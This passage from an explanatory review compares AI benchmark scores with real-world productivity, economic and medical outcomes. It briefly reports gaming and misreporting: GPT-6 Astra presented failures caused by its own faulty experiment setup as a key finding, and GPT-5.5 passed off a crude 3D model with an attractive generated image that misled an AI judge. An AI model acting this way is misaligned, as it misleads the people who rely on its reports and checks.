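The human patches had an advantage because they had already gone through review, whereas each AI patch was a first attempt that the model had no chance to revise. METR thinks better instructions and a round of feedback would fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers were asked to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The difference ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so the average depends a good deal on which four people did the judging. It would be a mistake to apply the "half" figure to the models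 of late 2026, which are several generations newer. The comparison is still good evidence that a model scoring 60% on this kind of benchmark can't necessarily handle 60% of a project's bug reports.

### The trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Its results apply to the tools of that time.

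METR's researchers recruited 16 developers, some through their professional networks and some by contacting contributors to large, popular projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them very well. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, about two hours long on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. Because the tasks were listed beforehand, the results couldn't look better just because AI users wrote longer code or split their work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

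The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

and the estimate was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In the raw averages the difference was 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that using the developers' forecasts.

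| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI and kept misjudging it after months of using it in the study. This is a serious problem for any company that decides whether to buy a coding tool by asking its programmers whether they feel faster.

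Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the contributors' unwritten knowledge. The same tools might well have sped up a beginner or someone starting a small new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming otherwise.

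The sample was only sixteen developers, who reported their own working times, and the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero. Still, the slowdown remained when the researchers changed how they measured and analysed it. Leading models could already fix 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves, yet using AI slowed these expert developers.

Some of the developers said that the work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. Easier work benefits them even if it is slower, although an employer who pays by the hour may value it less.

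### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider variety of projects. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

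The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to give up AI, even for half of their tasks. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

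METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much larger. One participant also finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The refusals show that some developers value AI enough to turn down paid work to keep using it, but this is only limited evidence that it makes them faster. Developers in the first trial also valued AI, and they misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would probably make it even harder to find volunteers.

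### Other estimates from 2026

METR (2026) used a language model, rather than a comparison group, to estimate how much AI sped up its staff. The model processed 5,305 records of work that seven staff members had done with Claude Code in January and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. The researcher who ran the analysis treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the actual speedup.

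Such figures are high partly because people who have AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but without AI they would not have built it, because the project didn't need one. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separate questions about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

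Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, to its engineers. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict what early adopters would have produced without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading over nearly four months.

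Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Adopters might have been on busier projects, for example. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster. The engineers also had older AI tools in their editors throughout, so 24% is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so their finding that Copilot raised output about twice as much as Claude Code deserves some caution.

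METR estimated that tasks took its returning developers 18% less time, which would let a person do 22% more of them in the same hours. That is close to Microsoft's 24%, though METR's figure is uncertain enough that the match may be a coincidence. Still, a gain of around a fifth seems more believable for early 2026 than the threefold speedup people reported. Some heavy users probably gained much more, and the models have improved since.

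### The rewrite of Bun

Averages like these can miss projects that nobody would have started without AI. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to convert all 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May.

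Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When one wrote code, at least two others reviewed it, with instructions to look for reasons it wouldn't work. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for instance, the copies kept disrupting each other's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. At list prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, and such estimates tend to be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the original program keeps gaining features that developers must then add to the new one.

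Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so they worked unchanged on the new version. They make more than a million checks, far more than come with a typical SWE-bench task, but they did not catch 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an instruction that always ran in the Zig version worked in Rust while developers were testing but was missing from the finished Rust version.

The AI-assisted rewrite of Bun had no control group, but one engineer clearly couldn't have rewritten half a million lines by hand in 11 days. The benefit is harder to work out. AI would have saved three engineer-years if the team had otherwise done the rewrite by hand, but Sumner says "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep the old version and go on fixing its bugs one at a time, so the benefit is whatever users gain from having the new version instead.

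The new version fixes 128 bugs and is about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows. After building the same project 2,000 times, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux but that "barely anyone noticed". Going mostly unnoticed is a success for a change of this size, but a much smaller one than "a year's work in 11 days" suggests.

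Generalising from Bun is also risky. Few projects have such thorough tests, or a creator who has access to an unreleased model and works for the company that sells it. People tend to write about the rewrites that worked, so the published accounts would look much the same even if many others had failed.

### From more code to better software

Large changes are becoming more common in at least one other project. Epoch AI had AI models estimate the human effort behind 7,524 merged changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, Codex is not a typical project, and saving effort doesn't necessarily make the program more useful to the people who run it.

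Merged code can also make more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which tracks the work of engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

Bugs per developer would rise if everyone wrote more code of the same quality. Incidents per pull request are more worrying because they account for the number of changes, although larger changes could explain part of the increase. None of this proves that AI caused the problems, since companies that adopt it may be changing other things too. The review is also not always reliable. It describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged" in METR's follow-up, but METR's own figures went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

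Longer reviews affect who gains from AI. If AI saves a programmer two hours on a change but adds an hour to the review, the team still saves an hour overall. On an open-source project, however, the programmer may work for a company and the reviewer may be a volunteer. The company then saves two hours while the volunteer loses one. That lost hour is an externality, and neither a benchmark score nor a count of merged pull requests includes it.

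People who maintain software need to understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made programmers more productive but harmed their understanding. A team may then struggle to fix the code when something breaks, because nobody knows why it works as it does. Several Microsoft engineers similarly worried that junior colleagues may not learn to recognise when an agent's code could be better.

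Bun is an encouraging example for security. Many of its old bugs came from mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after releasing it, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The Rust compiler rejects most code with such mistakes. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to rule out some of these mistakes instead, often because the code calls a library written in C or C++. Since the rewrite, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It also feeds unusual input to the parts of Bun that read files, and 100 billion such runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes. An ordinary test suite might never have found those faults, because it only covers input its programmers thought of. Nobody can tell from the number of fixes how many security holes remain, or whether a version written by hand would have had fewer.

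## Tests of professional work and the output of the economy

Bun came with more than a million automatic checks, but audit memos and advertising videos have no comparable checks, so the main tests of general office work rely on people to judge the finished product. These tests produce very different results for the same generation of models. Economists have found only small effects of AI on wages, hours and national output.

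### Four ways of judging finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and attached the files needed. The tasks take about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the field compare the model's output with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model scored 47.6% at the launch in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 the following April.

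Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from whole projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, such as a floor plan, a 3D model of a piece of jewellery or an animated advertisement. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in all, according to Epoch AI (*Remote Labor Index*). Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good by a paying client's standards.

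The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. A later ranking from Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Those scores correspond to 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects, so the top two agents differ by one project.

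Three people judge each project, and Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. The rate is high mostly because nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative as more of the AI's work comes close to being acceptable.

Mercor took a third approach and gave people the same tasks as the models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to complete four month-end closes, in which a company settles its books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the working files, do the calculations and deliver a table. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each of which took less than ten minutes. Each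 requirement met cost $0.21 with the model and $10.35 with the accountants.

The accountants Mercor calls junior averaged five and a half years of experience. Companies close their books every month with the help of people like them, so their average score of 37% partly reflects the test's design. Mercor originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with compounding traps, so that one overlooked number could ruin the score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30%. Mercor also simplified the tasks for the study. On the full benchmark, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports only 54.5% for Opus 5 and 61.8% for the leader, Opus 5.5.

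Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. Epoch then marked the output against the requirements it would apply to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

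| Test | What the system receives | What counts as success | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A written task with its files | An expert prefers it to a professional's work, or calls a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | 21.25% (Opus 5.5) |
| Mercor's accounting study | A company's files and exact instructions | The share of listed requirements met | 100% (Opus 5), against 37% for accountants |
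| Epoch Automation Reports | About what a new employee gets | Meeting all of the employer's requirements | Best models met 65% of them |

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the standard each test uses. To win a GDPval comparison, a model only has to beat another answer, which may have faults. Suppose two people summarise a contract, and one summary is clearer but gives the wrong expiry date. A judge might reasonably prefer the clearer summary, but nobody should send it to a client. A model can also produce work that an employer would gladly use and still lose to an excellent human answer.

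The tests also differ in how much they leave the model to work out. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra designed one experiment in which it set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who knew what the experiment was for would probably have suspected the setup first.

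Results are very different for coding tasks without such ambiguity. On an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The AI has the documentation and can run the original as often as it likes, so it can always check whether its copy behaves correctly. In Epoch's office tasks, the only check is the judgement of the person who asked. Models have rebuilt a text-conversion program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks.

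Task length doesn't seem to be a good measure of difficulty for freelance projects, though METR uses it as one in its research on programming. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human hours increased. For example, current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Much of the gap between GDPval and the RLI therefore probably comes from the kind of work involved. The RLI has a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio, which require software that agents still operate badly.

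The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of tasks. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture of it made by an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and an agent that handles such software badly may not. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

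OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model does demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". That may well be true compared with other models, and none of the figures above contradicts it. But a buyer could easily take it to mean that the work is ready to use, although human judges rejected about four fifths of Astra's freelance projects.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

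The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that every model has an ability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × (*C* − *D*))).

Epoch chooses the values that best fit all known scores. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, much as the Arena's formula compares models that were never matched against each other. Epoch fixes the scale by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. The estimates change as results come in. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 shortly after its release to 169 in October.

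A single score does not show how a model's performance differs between fields. Lee computed separate versions of the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software. Index points also do not correspond to amounts of work. Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but nobody can say how many more tasks an employer could hand over at 174 than at 169. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

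Still, the index has some use in predicting real work. Opus 5.5, which shared first place on it in October, also leads the RLI. Hardt found something similar in image recognition, where the models' ranking carried over to new data better than their scores did.

### The cost of trying AI first

Suppose a job takes a professional seven hours by hand. The professional gives it to an AI first, at a negligible cost in time, and spends one hour reviewing the result. If the output isn't usable, the professional starts again from nothing. If *p* is the chance that the output is usable, then

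expected time = 1 + (1 − *p*) × 7 hours.

Suppose a job takes 7 hours by hand, reviewing a model's attempt takes 1 hour, and the attempt is usable with probability *p*. If a worker tries the model first and does the job by hand when the attempt fails, the job takes 4.5 hours on average at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.1 it takes 7.3 hours, which is slower than working by hand from the start. The two methods take the same time on average when *p* equals the review time divided by the time by hand, which here is one seventh, or about 14%.

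People don't have to throw a failed attempt away, however. The right-hand column below assumes that they can repair it in three hours.

| Chance the output is usable | Expected time if failures are redone | Expected time if failures are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 20% | 6.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If repair is that easy, a model can save a lot of time while failing nine tasks out of ten. The RLI's automation rate may therefore be a poor measure of how useful a model is to a freelancer who wants a first draft. A person who knows which jobs the AI tends to get right will save even more time, since the formula assumes that they try it on every job.

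Other assumptions in the calculation favor the AI. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project, because a smaller budget would have cut off too many attempts. If the model had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), while the median project was worth $200. The actual cost was lower, but the price of the model was clearly not negligible in this case.

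The reviewer can also make mistakes. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the reviewer accepts one bad output in ten. Then 5% of all jobs go out with a serious fault, which we assume the professional would not have made alone. The average time falls to 4.15 hours, because the reviewer no longer redoes those jobs, and the apparent saving is 2.85 hours per job. Trying AI first loses more time than it saves if each fault takes more than 57 hours to put right (2.85 ÷ 0.05), which is possible for a wrong tax filing but not for a clumsy slide.

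Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to grow quickly once models meet an employer's full standard, because people can then stop checking every output. This has already happened with one of their tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. The 65% therefore excludes some work that models can already do.

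### Wages, hours and firms

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of wages and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates in the paper's first version ruled out average effects above 1%.

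Productivity may have improved even though wages stayed flat. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7% of workers' productivity gains were passed on to them in pay. At 5%, a worker who gets 3% more done would earn 0.15% more, which is too little to detect. The rest of the gains may have gone to employers or customers, or given workers a less hurried day. The surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

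Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% fall in employment over the next three years. These answers deserve some scepticism, since the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed, and an executive has to judge a whole company, usually without a comparison group.

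In a newer paper, *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) are more optimistic about firms. They connect early productivity gains from AI with the creation of organisation capital, the methods and know-how that belong to a firm and not to any one of its workers. If AI adds to this capital, a survey of how many minutes people save will miss part of the benefit, because a better way of handling orders keeps helping the firm after the person who devised it has left. But a firm's gain isn't necessarily a gain to the economy, since some of it may come from taking customers away from rivals.

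Averages for whole occupations can also hide losses to particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI for automation, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But technology companies also ended a hiring boom in those years, and it is unclear how much of the decline that explains. If AI is responsible, many of the people affected were never hired in the first place, so a study of workers who use chatbots would not include them.

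### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Barton describes a similar puzzle today, in which benchmark scores are rising fast but AI seems to be adding little, if anything, to American productivity growth.

AI could save many workers time without visibly changing national productivity statistics. Suppose workers in half of the economy's jobs could use AI, half of those workers do, and each saves 3% of their time. The economy saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 3% = 0.75% of its working hours. Spread over two years, this would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even if workers used all the saved time productively. American productivity growth has often varied by more than that from one year to the next, so the effect would be hard to detect.

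*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) makes a more careful calculation of this kind. It estimates that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, and would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4% on average. Multiplying these gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs came from early studies of chatbots and from estimates of what AI could do before agents became capable. The method also counts only savings on existing work, so it would miss work that was previously impossible or too expensive, which Barton argues may be the most valuable output.

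Weak tests clearly explain part of the puzzle. Besides contamination and the preference for easily graded work, Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare new models with old ones rather than with people. Anyone who took GDPval's 84.9% as the share of office work that AI can do would expect an economic upheaval, but a similar reading of the RLI's 21% would lead them to expect a smaller change.

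Slow adoption was a good explanation in 2024 and is becoming a weaker one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. But people can use AI often without using it for much. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only an hour and a half a week.

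Firms take longer to reorganise around a new technology than to adopt it. The historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Something similar may be happening in offices. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot in dozens of large firms, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found that workers with the tool spent less time on email but no less time in meetings. Workers could change how they handled email on their own, but changing meetings would have required coordination with colleagues.

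Reorganising also makes the statistics look worse for a while. If a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to spend a year redesigning its processes around AI, its output falls by about 5%, although it is building something valuable that its accounts don't show. Later, output rises without an apparent cause. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes this pattern. It is a plausible account of the present, but it is hard to refute early on, because a technology that never raised output would look the same in its first years.

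The statistics also miss free use, because using a chatbot at home without paying adds almost nothing to GDP. This use matters a good deal for people's welfare, but it probably isn't the main solution to the paradox. One of the better-known estimates puts the unpaid benefit to American consumers at $97 billion for 2024, about 0.3% of GDP.

A simpler explanation is that people compare numbers from different years. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, and in late 2025 the best agent could still complete only six of the RLI's 240 projects. National statistics are published with a delay, and firms need time to react to a new model. The small effects found so far are therefore reasonably consistent with what AI could do in those years, but they are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

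### Revenue and GDP as measures of value

Even a large effect on the economy would not show whether people are better off. Companies and investors usually judge an AI product by its revenue, which measures private value to the seller. Revenue is also some evidence of value to buyers, since someone who pays $20 a month presumably expects at least $20 worth of benefit. But it leaves out *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price.

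In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to measure the benefit of generative AI. They offered people money to give it up for a month, and users wanted $98 on average. For about 82 million American users, that is roughly $97 billion a year. In the same year, the four leading providers earned only about $7 billion from these products in the United States. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the benefit went to users, and a company's sales are a very poor measure of it.

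However, the method treats people's own valuations as correct, even if they value a chatbot for its flattery. It also assumes that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested that assumption with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. The usual method would have shown a large benefit from a product that many of its users wished didn't exist. Some uses of AI could work the same way. If every job applicant uses a chatbot to write a better letter, none gains an advantage, but an applicant who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage.

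GDP has different problems. In a hypothetical example, a private customer pays a translator $100 for a translation worth $150 to the customer. A free chatbot then produces an equally good translation at a computing cost of $1. How much society gains depends on what the translator does with the freed time. The translator might find other paid work worth $70, or might have only free time, which the translator values at $10.

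| | Translator finds $70 of other work | Translator has free time worth $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | +$100 | +$100 |
| Translator | −$30 | −$90 |
| Computing cost | −$1 | −$1 |
| Social value | +$69 | +$9 |
| Measured GDP, roughly | −$30 | −$100 |

Society gains in both cases, but GDP falls. If the chatbot's translation were worth $20 less to the customer, society would lose $11 in the second case, but GDP would fall by the same amount as before. The chatbot earns no revenue in any of these cases.

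The second column is more worrying because displaced workers often recover slowly. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms and found them still earning about 25% less years later. Those workers lost their jobs in a deep industrial recession, so the figure may not apply to translators or accountants. But neither a chatbot's revenue nor its users' consumer surplus would include such a loss.

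GDP can also rise before anyone benefits. A new data centre counts as investment as soon as companies build it, whether or not its models prove useful. GDP doesn't subtract the pollution from the centre's power supply, and it includes any money the neighbours spend on air filters.

All of these measures count a dollar the same whoever receives it. People with more money can demand more to give up a chatbot, so their preferences count for more in estimates of consumer surplus, even if a poorer person depends on the chatbot more. The British Treasury's Green Book lets officials correct for this by giving extra weight to the gains and losses of people on low incomes. With such weights, the $90 the translator loses could easily count for more than the $100 the customer saves.

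## Medical test scores and the health of patients

Whether patients get better is a more direct measure of benefit than revenue or GDP. Researchers have checked this for a few AI systems, including one that clinics in Nairobi used on thousands of patients. The results are much less impressive than the scores AI models get on medical tests.

### From exam questions to simulated patients

Chatbots can now score highly on most medical licensing exams, as Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) notes. A typical exam question gives a patient's age, symptoms and test results in a paragraph and offers a few possible answers. The question writer has already selected the facts that matter. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has objected that "real patients don't come with ABC answer options", according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes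 Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models reply in conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, according to *Medmarks* (2026). A language model generated most of them from situations that doctors had listed, and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote separate criteria for each conversation. A grading model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum.

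Suppose a reply about chest pain earns 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 5 for using plain language. A plainly worded reply that asks how long the pain has lasted but never mentions an ambulance scores 50%. Averages over thousands of such scores can hide dangerous mistakes. The leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case. The models also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

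*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters and used them to test Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system starts each case with limited information and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who debate each step.

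*Science* published the study in October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while general physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

When the physicians were allowed to look things up, the gap between them and the AI shrank from 61 points to 47. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this hard, and that none took part in the comparison. Each case also has a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas a family doctor mostly sees people with colds and sore backs and has to notice the rare exception.

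The simulation did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) observes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard had already tested an OpenAI model in experiments that included actual emergency cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But at least some of the emergency patients had already been through the emergency department, so the model's answers came too late to affect them.

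### The Oxford trial with members of the public

Exams and simulations present the facts in an orderly form. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Oxford researchers tested what happens when an ordinary person has to supply those facts. They recruited 1,298 people online to represent the demographics of British adults, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The lead author, Andrew Bean, also led *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks.

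Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. Other clinicians supplied the correct diagnoses, according to Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University*. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as treat it at home or call an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

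The figures for the chatbots come from The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), and those for the fourth group from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
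| People using other methods | 47% | About 43% |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse at identifying the condition than people without one. The chatbots could name a relevant condition in nearly every case, so raising their exam scores would hardly have helped.

The models were much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming the illness, though the course of action probably matters more for a patient's safety. Even if everyone had typed in the whole scenario and followed the chatbot's advice exactly, they would have chosen the right course of action about 56% of the time instead of 43%. Someone who had seen only the 94.9% score for naming the illness would have expected them to choose correctly far more often.

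### What people left out and what they ignored

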